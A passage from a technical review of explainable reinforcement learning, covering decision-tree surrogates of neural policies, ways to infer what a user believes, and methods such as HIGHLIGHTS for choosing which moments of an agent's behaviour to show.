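
VIPER's weighting keeps trees small. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER produces significantly smaller trees than DAgger, though they still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. When a teacher has no Q-values because its training adjusted the policy directly, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability the teacher assigns to each action.

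*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents INTERPRETER, which turns neural policies into tree-shaped programs that people can explain and edit by hand. The trees use oblique tests, which can each combine several features, for instance by comparing the player's position with the ball's. The programs matched the performance of the networks they imitated.

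### When the surrogate and the agent disagree

Some policies can't be imitated well by a small model. As *Iterative Bounding MDPs* points out, a decision tree that poorly approximates the policy it imitates also performs poorly. Qian and colleagues give recent figures in *ReShap*. They trained agents with three standard algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C) on LunarLander and two Atari games, then recorded 1,000 episodes of play. To these recordings they fitted three kinds of surrogate, or simpler model: a decision tree, logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the number of an action.

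| Task and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

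The percentages give each surrogate's return relative to that of the agent it imitates. Linear regression fails because it treats the numbers that label actions as quantities. In LunarLander, action 0 is to do nothing, 1 fires the left engine and 2 fires the main engine, so a surrogate whose output falls midway between 0 and 2 fires the left engine.

The table omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each pressed the same button throughout. Each agent's tree had a single leaf and matched its actions perfectly. These results don't measure the method's quality, but a developer could see immediately from a one-leaf tree that the agent ignores the screen.

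The last row shows that a surrogate's score is a poor guide to how well it explains the agent. The tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the agent's return. Logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states and earned nearly twice the agent's return. One reason is that the agreement figure counts all states equally, although firing the wrong engine does more harm just above the ground than high up. Qian and colleagues also collected their examples only while the original agent was in control, so a surrogate that drifted off course would have reached states it had no examples for. VIPER's first and third steps address these two problems.

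Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and agreement with the network a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the network. Disagreement then no longer matters, because the readable policy is the agent, and the owner only has to decide whether the loss of performance is acceptable. But if the network stays in control and the surrogate only explains it, agreement matters more. A user who relied on the logistic surrogate to predict the DQN agent would be wrong in 27% of states, even if the surrogate could land the spacecraft well.

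### How much can a person read?

A tree with more branches can usually imitate its teacher more closely, but at some point it becomes too complex for anyone to follow. Qian and colleagues print their trees only to a depth of three to keep them legible, but their returns and agreement figures come from the full trees, so those results don't measure how well the printed versions perform.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for a way to measure readability without user studies, which are expensive. They used imitation, including VIPER's weighting, to produce about 40,000 policies of different kinds, and wrote them all as programs. They then "unfolded" the programs by writing out every calculation separately, because one line of code that multiplies two matrices can contain hundreds of operations.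 Finally, they measured each program's length and the time it took to compute an action.

Unfolding matters because policies that might each take up only a few lines of ordinary code can require very different numbers of operations. In LunarLander, reading an action off a decision tree of depth three takes three comparisons. Logistic regression multiplies eight features by a separate weight for each of four actions, which makes 32 multiplications. A small network with one hidden layer of 64 units needs 8 × 64 + 64 × 4 = 768 multiplications.

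Computing time is the better guide for a user who asks about one trip to the pantry. In a full tree ten levels deep, checking a single decision takes ten comparisons, which is tedious but possible. Program length is the better guide for a developer who has to approve the robot, because understanding the whole policy means studying 1,024 rules, one for each leaf of the tree.

Kohler and colleagues found that no kind of policy was best on every task, so developers can't assume that trees, or any other form, will be the most readable option. Their measures also don't reflect whether the features a policy tests mean anything to a person, since a computer takes as long to test "feature 13" as "vertical velocity".

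### Objects and named concepts

This problem affects the Atari results in *ReShap*. A neural network condenses each screen into 16 numbers, called features, and the trees compare these with thresholds. In a typical path for Ms. Pac-Man, the agent takes action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues used a language model to put such paths into English, and the output was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold and the other two did not. Since nobody knows what the features stand for, a player of Ms. Pac-Man learns nothing from this explanation.

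Their human study used one of these trees. Fifty participants received the tree and the feature values for four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would select. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they present the results only as charts and do not state how many answers were right. They also did not compare the tree with any other form of explanation.

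The published questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but the path above tests other features against thresholds of about 20 or less, so participants may have seen a different version of the tree. Either way, the task shows whether people can compare numbers and follow branches, but not whether they understand why Ms. Pac-Man turned left, because ghosts, pellets and walls don't appear in the tree.

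One remedy is to describe states by the objects in them. Saulières reports that Sieusahai and Guzdial first identify the sprites in a video game, the small images that represent characters and things, and then train a surrogate tree on the sprites and their positions. A test in such a tree can be about the distance to a ghost. Object-oriented MDPs also describe transitions in terms of objects and the relations between them. For the drink robot, such a description would include that taking a can out of the refrigerator leaves one fewer inside. Sakai and Nagai want a decision space to contain this kind of fact, which a tree policy leaves out.

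*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, July 2026) starts from concepts that people have named. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. In the main experiment, two agents share a simulated warehouse of 11 by 10 cells with 32 shelves, two of which are wanted at any time. Each agent sees up to three cells away and can move forward, turn left or right, and load or unload a shelf. The researchers defined four concepts: what the agent is carrying, and the direction and distance to a wanted shelf, to a delivery point and to the other agent.

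For each recorded step, they gave a program called ILASP the facts that held at the time, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take. ILASP then looked for the shortest set of rules that would produce the action taken and none of the others. Put into English, three of the rules for one agent are:

- Move forward if the agent is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north.
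- Turn right if the agent is carrying a wanted shelf and a delivery point is at least one cell to the east.
- Move forward if the agent is carrying a wanted shelf and the other agent is somewhere to the east.

The first two make sense immediately. The third is just as easy to read, but it is hard to see why the other agent's position is a reason to move forward. A rule written in named concepts can be understandable and still seem unreasonable. It may reflect an odd habit of the agent, a coincidence in the examples or a missing concept.

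Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules fit with what they call the activation rate. For an action a, it is

(steps where the agent took a and the rules also give a) ÷ (steps where the agent took a)

Taken together, the rules accounted for about 8% of the agents' actions early in training and almost 30% at their peak. This measure is lenient because it doesn't penalise rules for giving an action that the agent did not take. The rule "always move forward", for example, would score 100% for moving forward.

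The rate for individual actions is more informative. It grew significantly for loading but hardly changed for movement. Veronese and colleagues suggest this is because loading serves one purpose, whereas an agent can replace one movement with others, such as three left turns for a right turn. Similarly, the rules for a simulated car at a road junction described speeding up and slowing down well, but not keeping a constant speed, which covers both crawling and driving fast. The loading rules also worked fairly well in larger warehouses. An agent could use these figures to decide which of its rules to mention. It could then explain its loading by rule and say that it has no good rule for its turns.

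Veronese and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on a particular audience, so their study had no human participants and did not test whether warehouse workers could predict the agents better after reading the rules.

### Landmarks and abstract states

People also had to choose those four concepts and write the code that recognises them. Sakai and Nagai hope a robot with a world model can make this work unnecessary. Such a robot already represents states and transitions, and only needs to group them into units a person would recognise.

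One method, by Zhang and colleagues, compares the world model's internal representations of different states. It identifies a landmark wherever many representations lie close together, then links the landmarks into a graph. The robot can then describe a route as a handful of landmarks instead of thousands of camera images.

Topin and Veloso's abstracted policy graphs, which Saulières describes, group states in which the agent takes the same action and the same features matter to that choice. Each group becomes a point on the graph, labelled with its action, and arrows show how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. Suppose the drink robot heads for the pantry from three spots in the kitchen, each time because the refrigerator shelf is bare. The graph merges these three states into one point. If the robot's chances of reaching the pantry next are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the arrow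 to the pantry shows their average, 0.9. The graph is easier to read than the full policy, but it hides that the robot is less likely to reach the pantry from one spot than from the others.

These groupings do not come with names, so a person has to look at the landmarks and give them meaning, as Sakai and Nagai note. Bekkemoen and Langseth's ASAP method makes this easier by displaying a typical state from each group. This works on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, because a picture of the car on the left-hand slope is clear enough. A picture of a bare refrigerator shelf is more ambiguous, since the group might stand for an empty refrigerator, an open door or a light being on.

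### Can an agent do without human labels?

None of the methods in this section builds a readable decision space entirely without human help. Sakai and Nagai listed such a method as missing in 2021. Their own earlier system explained plans using a world model it had learned by itself, but only where the observations were already discrete and interpretable. Causal graphs, another way to represent what leads to what, also depend on people to choose the factors.

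The methods differ in where people contribute. LunarLander's trees are readable because the simulator's makers supplied a feature called vertical velocity. Veronese and colleagues wrote their concepts by hand. *ReShap* learned its Atari features automatically, and they were meaningless to people.

Motion-Oriented Reinforcement Learning, another method in Saulières's survey, comes closer. It learned to outline moving objects in 59 Atari games from on-screen movement alone, without human labels, and a user can recognise a ball or an enemy from the outlines. But it cannot name the objects, so it could not produce a sentence such as "the refrigerator is empty". It would also have trouble with things that matter to the drink robot but rarely move, such as ice in a freezer.

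Qian and colleagues plan to use vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text, to supply meaningful features. Developers would then not have to label each new environment, although the labels would still come from the people who wrote the models' training text. The labels could also be wrong. If a feature responds to the refrigerator light but the model labels it "refrigerator empty", the robot's explanation will be clear but will cite something that did not influence its choice.

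Actions, like states, need names that people understand. A robot's basic actions may be motor commands, and "turn joint four by two degrees" doesn't help a user who wants a drink understand what the robot is doing. Twenty of the works Saulières counts as readable policies are hierarchical. In these, a high-level policy chooses among skills, and a low-level policy carries out each one. If the skills have names such as "fetch ice", a user can follow the high-level policy without knowing how the arm moves. In several of these works, people provide the names or the symbolic actions. Sakai and Nagai would prefer a robot that works out its own set of actions and gives them meaning by comparing the state before each one with the state after. It might find that one recurring sequence of arm movements always ends with ice in a cup.

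## How can an agent find out what its user believes?

Even if the drink robot can represent refrigerators, cans and ice in terms its user understands, it still has to discover that this user thinks there is a can in the refrigerator. The robot can't observe that belief, so it must either infer it from what the user says and does or find an explanation that works without knowing what the user believes.

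### What the agent has to estimate

A user may find the robot's walk to the pantry odd because they are wrong about what is in the kitchen (their decision space, M_U), fail to put together facts they know (their planner, P_U), or misunderstand the robot, for instance by believing that its gripper can't pick up ice.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) separates model reconciliation, which corrects the user's picture of the task, from inference reconciliation, which helps the user work out what follows from that picture. A system can help with inference by simplifying the problem or by answering questions about single steps. A robot that confuses the two kinds of reconciliation will tell a user about ice they already know is there, instead of helping them work out what the ice means for the task.

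A user's beliefs about the robot are the hardest to infer from behaviour. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that people's actions show how they see their own task, which may differ from what they expect of a robot. A robot that watches its user drop ice into a glass can't tell from this whether the user thinks the robot could do the same. Most methods estimate only one kind of belief and take the others as given.

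### Working back from a question

"Why don't you go to the refrigerator?" reveals that the user thinks the refrigerator is the right choice. In their 2023 paper, Sakai and Nagai use such remarks to search through the worlds a user might have in mind. They assume that the user plans as the robot does, so any disagreement must come from M_U. The method has four steps:

1. The robot practises in many versions of its environment. For each version it draws a graph, in which the points are states and the lines join states it has moved between.
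2. An algorithm called graph2vec turns each graph into a vector, here a list of 16 numbers. Graphs that share many local patterns get similar vectors.
3. The user says that the robot should take a certain action in a certain state. The robot averages the vectors of the worlds in which its policy would do so, and subtracts the average for the worlds in which it would not. The result, the query vector, points from worlds where the user would be wrong towards worlds where they would be right.
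4. The robot scores every candidate world and picks the highest.

The score for world i, with vector v_i, is

similarity(query vector, v_i − v_obs) − λ × distance(v_i, v_obs)

Here v_obs is the vector of the world the robot observes. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The weight λ sets how strongly the robot assumes the user's world resembles its own. If the user has made several remarks, the robot adds up the similarities.

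In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, the robot observes that the refrigerator is empty and the drinks are in the pantry. This world has the vector (0, 0). The user says the robot should go to the refrigerator. The robot would do that in the first two worlds below, whose vectors average (1, 0.5), but not in the third world or the observed one, whose vectors average (0, 0.5). The query vector is the first average minus the second, which is (1, 0).

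| World the user may have in mind | Vector | Similarity | Score with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can in the refrigerator, drinks in the pantry | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Can in the refrigerator, drinks in the cellar | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Empty refrigerator, drinks in the cellar | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.05 |

The robot settles on the world that differs from its own only in the can.

Sakai and Nagai tested the method in a simulated grid where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a corner. The positions of the key and door vary between worlds. One agent showed the actions it thought a second agent would expect, the second objected where it disagreed, and the first revised its estimate of the second agent's world. It needed 5.53 revisions on average to find that world. Choosing at random among the worlds that fitted the objections took 20.72 revisions, or 8.69 if the worlds also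 had to fit the second agent's preferred actions up to the objection.

The "user" in these tests was another program, which planned well and objected whenever it disagreed. A person may instead let four odd steps pass and then ask "What on earth are you doing?", which doesn't name a state or an action. The method also needs many practice worlds. The world that satisfied a remark with the fewest changes ranked first in 40 trials out of 100 when there were 300 practice worlds, but in only nine when there were 50. A real kitchen would probably require more, because it can vary in many more ways than the position of a key and a door.

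### Watching what the user does

Users who are confused don't always ask. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a robot cook that infers what its human partner is trying to do from their movements and from what it has already told them. The robot has a plan that gives each of them a series of jobs. It considers several candidate states of mind, simulates the path a person would take under each, and measures how far the partner's real path differs. It then updates each candidate:

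new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−difference/T) × κⁿ

The constant T sets how much deviation the robot tolerates, and n is the number of times the robot has explained that candidate to the partner. Because κ is greater than 1, each explanation makes the robot more confident that the partner now understands correctly.

Suppose a robot's plan requires its partner to fetch a plate, but the robot assigns equal probability to the partner going for the plate or for lettuce. The partner's path differs by 3 from the route to the plate and by 1 from the route to the lettuce, and T is 1. The probability that the partner is fetching the plate falls from 50% to 12%. If that is below a set threshold, the robot says what it and its partner should each be doing and shows pictures of the result. If the robot had already explained about the plate once, and κ were 2, the same path would leave the probability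 at 21%. If the partner still keeps going for the lettuce after the explanation, the robot changes its plan.

Gao and colleagues had 27 students make two orders of apple juice with this robot in a video game. One group received no explanations, one received them after 9.3 seconds of inactivity, and one received them when the robot's estimate of their state of mind indicated a need. On the first order, the third group was faster than the group without explanations (p = 0.044), but the overall test across the three groups was not significant (p = 0.152). Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect, and values below 0.05 usually count as significant. On the second order, the groups did not differ. Students rated the robot more helpful when it estimated their state of mind than under either alternative.

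The comparison with the timer matters most because it separates the benefit of modelling the user from the benefit of giving any explanation. In that comparison, the difference in speed was not significant either (p = 0.120). The study therefore gives only weak evidence that the user model saved time, though with ten people in each of those groups, it could easily have missed a real gain.

Behaviour is also ambiguous. Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, imagines a robot that helps an elderly person with their medication. The person hesitates and doesn't mention the pills, perhaps because they think they have already taken them, have forgotten them, or are avoiding the subject. Gena proposes that the robot keep all three hypotheses, each with a level of confidence, and ask a tactful question. Gena has not yet tested this conceptual framework.

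### Treating the user as a learner

A user's beliefs about an agent also change as they watch it. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, and usually a machine does it to learn what a person wants. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) instead have the person infer the robot's reward function. Their simulated self-driving car chooses which examples of its driving to show so that a viewer will infer how it weighs safety against speed.

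The car's reward is a weighted sum of five features, including its distance from another car, its acceleration and how much it turns. A perfect reasoner would reject any weights under which the path they saw was not the best, and could learn the right weights from one well-chosen example. Real people can't tell the best path from one that is slightly worse, so Huang and colleagues devised five models of imperfect viewers. In some, the viewer rejects weights that predict a path too far from the one they saw, while in others the viewer only considers those weights less likely. The models also differ in whether they measure distance by reward, position on the road or strategy, such as merging ahead of or behind another car.

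The researchers showed each model's examples to a different group of people, 161 in all after exclusions. Participants then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations and rated their confidence. The best examples came from the model in which viewers reject weights outright if the predicted path looks too different on the road. They worked better than the single example for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but that figure overstates the evidence because Huang and colleagues picked this model as the best of five using the same participants' scores. Its examples were also not significantly better than eight random ones (p = 0.23).

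The researchers traced the problem to examples that left out some of the car's strategies. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse than people who had seen neither. When the researchers added examples to cover every strategy, the model's examples beat random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple tests). Random examples that covered every strategy were not significantly better than ordinary random examples (p = 0.159). A useful model of the viewer therefore has to include the conclusions people draw from what they haven't seen.

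Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, question whether people infer rewards at all. A person might instead expect an agent to do what it did in similar situations, which is how a method called imitation learning works. Suppose two people see the drink robot pass a warm drink and walk further for a cold one. The person who infers rewards concludes that the robot will walk some distance for a cold drink, and can predict what it will do in another house. The person who expects it to repeat what it did learns only that it turns left at the kitchen door.

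Lage and colleagues tested how much this matters by writing programs that learn in each way and giving them short summaries of an agent's behaviour. The tasks were a grid of 81 squares, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment with two drugs. Each summary contained 24 states with their actions, or 12 for Pac-Man. They built some summaries for the program that infers rewards and others for the one that imitates, then measured how well each program could reconstruct the agent's policy, averaging over 75 runs.

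Summaries generally worked best for the kind of learner they were built for, and a mismatch usually made the reconstruction much worse. There were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the program that infers rewards did about equally well with either summary. In the HIV simulator, the imitating program predicted few actions correctly from one of the mismatched summaries, but its policy performed nearly as well as the original.

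The researchers then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions from such summaries, 75 in the grid task and 72 in the HIV task. They conclude that people reason differently in different contexts, and that matching the summary to their reasoning improves their predictions in some cases. An agent therefore can't rely on one fixed model of P̂_U, even for the same person. For example, someone familiar with kitchens may reason from the robot's goals there, but use imitation when it adjusts the heating.

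### Language models that track beliefs

Recent work uses language models to track who believes what. A model that has read a whole story often answers from what is true instead of from what a character could know. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) addresses this error by processing the story one event at a time. It records what each character could observe, updates that character's beliefs from those observations alone, and works out what the character would do given those beliefs and their goal. It then rejects any answer that requires the character to know something they did not see or hear.

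In the drink example, the user is in the garden when the brother takes the last can. Because the user doesn't see him take it, the method would predict that the user still expects to find it in the refrigerator. This prediction is the M̂_U that the robot needs.

On five sets of test questions, GPT-5.4 answered 73% correctly when asked directly and about 96% with the method. A much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 46% to 95%. But the "users" were characters in stories, and the tests did not check whether anyone understood an agent better after an explanation.

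Stories are also easier than real households because they list the relevant events and who was present, whereas a robot has to detect these through its sensors. A user may be in the kitchen when the brother opens the refrigerator but miss it because they are looking at their phone. The high scores suggest that language models can do the reasoning if they have an accurate record of what each person noticed, but that record will be hard for a household robot to obtain.

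### Explaining without being sure

An agent that can't settle on one estimate of its user's beliefs can look for an explanation that works for all the likely ones. Sreedharan and colleagues describe how to do this with a model that marks some facts as uncertain and gives each a probability. If there are k uncertain facts, the user may have any of 2^k models. An explanation's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it makes the agent's plan look optimal. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, so it works whichever model the user has.

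Suppose the drink robot estimates a 70% chance that the user believes there is a can in the refrigerator and, independently, a 60% chance that the user knows about the ice. The pantry plan makes sense only to a user who knows that the refrigerator is empty and that there is ice.

| What the robot says | When the plan then makes sense | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The user already knew both facts | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
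| There is ice | The user already knew the refrigerator was empty | 0.3 |
| The refrigerator is empty | The user already knew about the ice | 0.6 |
| Both | Always | 1 |

Checking every model soon becomes impractical, since 20 uncertain facts give more than a million models. Sreedharan and colleagues show that it is enough to check the most permissive model, in which every uncertain fact makes the task easier, and the most restrictive, in which every uncertain fact makes it harder. If the plan works in the restrictive model, it works in all of them. If the permissive model allows no better plan, neither does any other model, because any plan that works in another model also works in the permissive one. When the robot says only that the refrigerator is empty, there is still no ice in the restrictive model, so the plan fails the check.

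Because the robot aims for certainty, it will sometimes tell people what they already know. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this can be annoying and may reduce trust. Their alternative is a conditional explanation, in which the agent asks the person questions before stating facts. If the drink robot first asks about the ice, there is a 60% chance that it can leave that fact out, so it states 1.4 facts on average instead of 2. In practice, asking saves nothing, because "Did you know there's ice in the freezer?" takes as long to say as the fact and reveals it.

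Questions are more useful when one answer rules out many models. For example, a rescue robot asks its commander whether she knows that a path has collapsed. If she does, its plan looks optimal in every model she might still have, and the robot doesn't need to say anything more. She may still be wrong about other things, and Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that taking advantage of such gaps could be seen as lying by omission.

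### Predicting what will puzzle people

The agent may not need an explicit model of the user's beliefs at all. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, train a program to predict whether a person will find a step in the agent's behaviour explicable. Its input is the step and the messages the person has already received. To explain a series of steps, the agent looks for the set of messages that minimises

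cost of the messages + α × number of steps the user would still find inexplicable

where α sets how much a puzzling step matters compared with the effort of communicating.

In one user study, a warehouse robot with a full battery takes a detour to its charging station. The station is also where fragile boxes go for inspection, and the robot is carrying one. The researchers recruited 45 people online, showed them examples of the robot's routes and gave them messages in random order. They trained a decision tree on 38 participants' answers, and it scored 0.935 on answers held back from training.

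The tree predicted that one message, that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, would be enough to explain the detour. People could then infer that the box was fragile. A minimally complete explanation would have been longer because it doesn't rely on the user to infer a missing fact. Learning from people's reactions thus accounts for how they reason and what they expect of the robot, without estimating either separately.

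The high score calls for some caution because it is easier to achieve if most steps along a route puzzle nobody. The researchers also excluded seven people who had found nothing odd in the first route, although an agent needs to recognise such users to avoid bothering them. Everyone had received the same briefing, so the study didn't test whether the tree works for people with different background knowledge.

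The method also selects messages for their effect on the user. Chakraborti and colleagues warn in their survey that an agent that does this may end up giving whatever explanations people find satisfying. The method therefore needs the same safeguard as model reconciliation, which requires every message to agree with the agent's own model.

### Does every user need a model?

One objection is that modelling individual users is too difficult and too intrusive. Sreedharan and colleagues compare the danger to targeted advertising on social media, and argue that people would be more guarded if they realised that an apparently simple tool was modelling their minds. Gena adds that a system may infer too much from behaviour, and wants users to be able to see and contest its inferences. The drink robot raises the same concern, because it can only tell that the user missed the brother's visit to the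 refrigerator if it has a record of who was in the kitchen and when.

To explain its plan, an agent needs to model only the user's beliefs that affect which plan looks best. In the kitchen, those are the user's beliefs about the can and the ice. The robot can identify them from its own model and ignore the user's moods, habits and other opinions.

An agent can also ask its user what they expect it to do. In a user study for *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people saw a simulated warehouse robot's statements about its plan in 12 scenarios and entered what they thought it would do. Such predictions show what someone expects of the robot more directly than their behaviour does. But entering them takes effort, and few people would do it for a small request such as a cold drink.

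Sreedharan and colleagues describe an easier option, in which the agent assumes the user knows none of the facts they might have missed. When the user suggests another plan, the agent gives the smallest set of facts that rules it out. This works even if the user knows more than the agent assumed. It is not enough if the user falsely believes something that makes the agent's own plan look impossible, such as that the freezer is broken, so the user must also be able to ask about individual steps.

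Developers can also model groups. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues suggest sorting users into types, training one predictor for each, and working out a new user's type from what puzzles them. Sakai and Nagai similarly want agents to apply what they learn from a few people to everyone else, instead of collecting masses of data on each person. A type can capture lasting differences, such as visitors not knowing where the pantry is, but not what one visitor has just seen in the refrigerator. For facts that change by the hour, asking a short question or saying one redundant sentence burdens the household less than logging everyone's movements.

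## Which moments of its behaviour should an agent show?

The drink robot may make a thousand movements between the sofa and the pantry, but its user needs to know about only one or two of them. Most researchers who study which moments to show look for ones that reveal how an agent behaves in general. Saulières lists 21 works that summarise a policy with selected sequences or critical states, but only four that pick out the most important elements of a given sequence, which is closer to what a puzzled user wants.

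### Why less can be better

Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, treat an explanation E as a set of states, each paired with the action the agent takes there. They want the smallest set that still works:

minimise |E|, subject to P(Reach(goal) | E) > α

Here |E| is the number of pairs, P is the probability of reaching the goal given the explanation, and α is the level of understanding the listener requires.

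The constraint represents likeliness. Likeliness alone would favour including every step, since an extra step rarely makes a route harder to follow. Simplicity and a narrow latent scope favour including fewer, because an extra detail may imply something the user hasn't observed. For example, if the robot mentions that it went the long way round the hall, the user may suppose that something was in the way and wonder why they can't see it.

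Sakai and colleagues have no clear way to measure how much a listener has understood, so they don't solve this problem directly. Instead, they find the steps the agent can hardly do without and show the ones the user doesn't know about. The more common method ranks states by how bad a mistake would be.

### The gap between the best and worst action

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as

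I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

To decide what a person should watch, HIGHLIGHTS uses essentially the same weight that VIPER gives each state when it trains a tree. That weight is ten times as large at the top of the staircase as where the drink robot chooses between the pantry and the refrigerator.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of clips. Once the collection is full, a new state replaces the one with the smallest gap, but only if the new state's gap is larger. In the experiments, it ran the agent for 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each, including ten states after the important one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection, so that five near-identical escapes don't fill the summary.

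Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS summaries on 40 people, using three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched clips of two agents without seeing their scores, chose one to play for them, and earned ten cents if it was the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games. For that pair, participants chose better than with random clips but were no more confident.

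In a second study with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for every pair of agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did even better on the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

Good clips of each agent may still be a poor way to compare them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the states with the largest gaps, which makes their summaries look alike too.

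More seriously, the gap comes from the agent's own Q-values. A robot that has never learned that stairs are dangerous will compute a small gap at the top of the staircase, so it will leave out the clip its owner most needs to see. Amir and Amir recognise this and suggest combining the importance values of several agents.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, hope that people will notice such omissions. They show users the states in which a policy treats the choice of action as critical, so that users can object if one is missing, doesn't belong or comes with the wrong action. Their measure subtracts the average Q-value from the highest, instead of the lowest. Two invented states show the difference:

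| Where the robot is | Q-values of its four actions | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the stairs, where one step leads to a fall | 6, 6, 6, −10 | 16 | 4 |
| On a narrow ledge, where only one step is safe | 6, −10, −10, −10 | 16 | 12 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank the stairs and the ledge equally, although a robot moving at random would usually be fine beside the stairs and would usually fall off the ledge.

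Huang and colleagues also give a definition that doesn't need Q-values, in which a state is critical if the policy's choice of action has low entropy, meaning the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works for agents trained to act as randomly as they can without losing reward. Ordinary training may produce an agent that always picks the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical.

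In one study, 60 people judged two policies for a simulated car on a motorway. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the second had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, one saw a minute of driving, and one saw random states. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations. Only the group shown critical states was significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). This group was also more willing than the others to leave either policy in control, so seeing critical states raised trust even in the worse policy.

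An earlier study with the video game Pong suggests that people are bad at spotting omissions. Huang and colleagues gave 72 people different accounts of a policy, including sets of critical states with deliberate errors. A wrong action sharply reduced trust (p < 0.0001), but a missing critical state did not significantly reduce it. The owner of a robot that ignores stairs may therefore not notice that its summary leaves out the staircase.

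### Other reasons to show a moment

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a large difference in value is only one reason to show a moment. They look for several kinds in the agent's records:

- **Frequent and infrequent situations** are the states the agent has visited most and least often.
- **Certain and uncertain situations** differ in how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the actions available. The measure is −Σ p ln p ÷ ln N, where p is the share of each action and N the number of actions. It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it does everything equally often.
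- **Maxima and minima** are states with a value at least as high, or at least as low, as every state that can follow.
- **Sequences** run along a likely path from a minimum to a maximum, for example from finding the refrigerator empty to handing over the drink.

The researchers tested these on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. They trained one agent to play well, another that saw cars from so far off that it often ran out of moves, and a third that was penalized so heavily for drowning that it never crossed the river. After exclusions, 77 people watched clips of all three and said where each agent normally spent its time. The table gives the distance between their answers and the truth, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

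| What the clips showed | Good player | Over-cautious player | Player afraid of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Minima | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Uncertain situations | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Frequent situations | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| One of each kind | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| One sequence | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A single sequence described the good player almost perfectly but worked less well for the two weak players. Maxima made both weak players look very different from how they actually played. Since a user doesn't know in advance what is wrong with an agent, the mixed summary is the safest choice, even though it was never the best. However, it had six clips, while most of the others had four.

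Viewers did badly with every kind of summary when asked where the player that avoided water needed practice. But Sequeira and Gervasio counted only the places where the player died as correct. The player never entered the river, so it never died there, and anyone who sensibly answered "the river" was marked wrong.

### Where the Q-value gap fails

The Q-value gap works well for Pac-Man and motorway driving because a wrong move can be fatal. It is less useful for most household errands, where a robot can turn back after a mistake.

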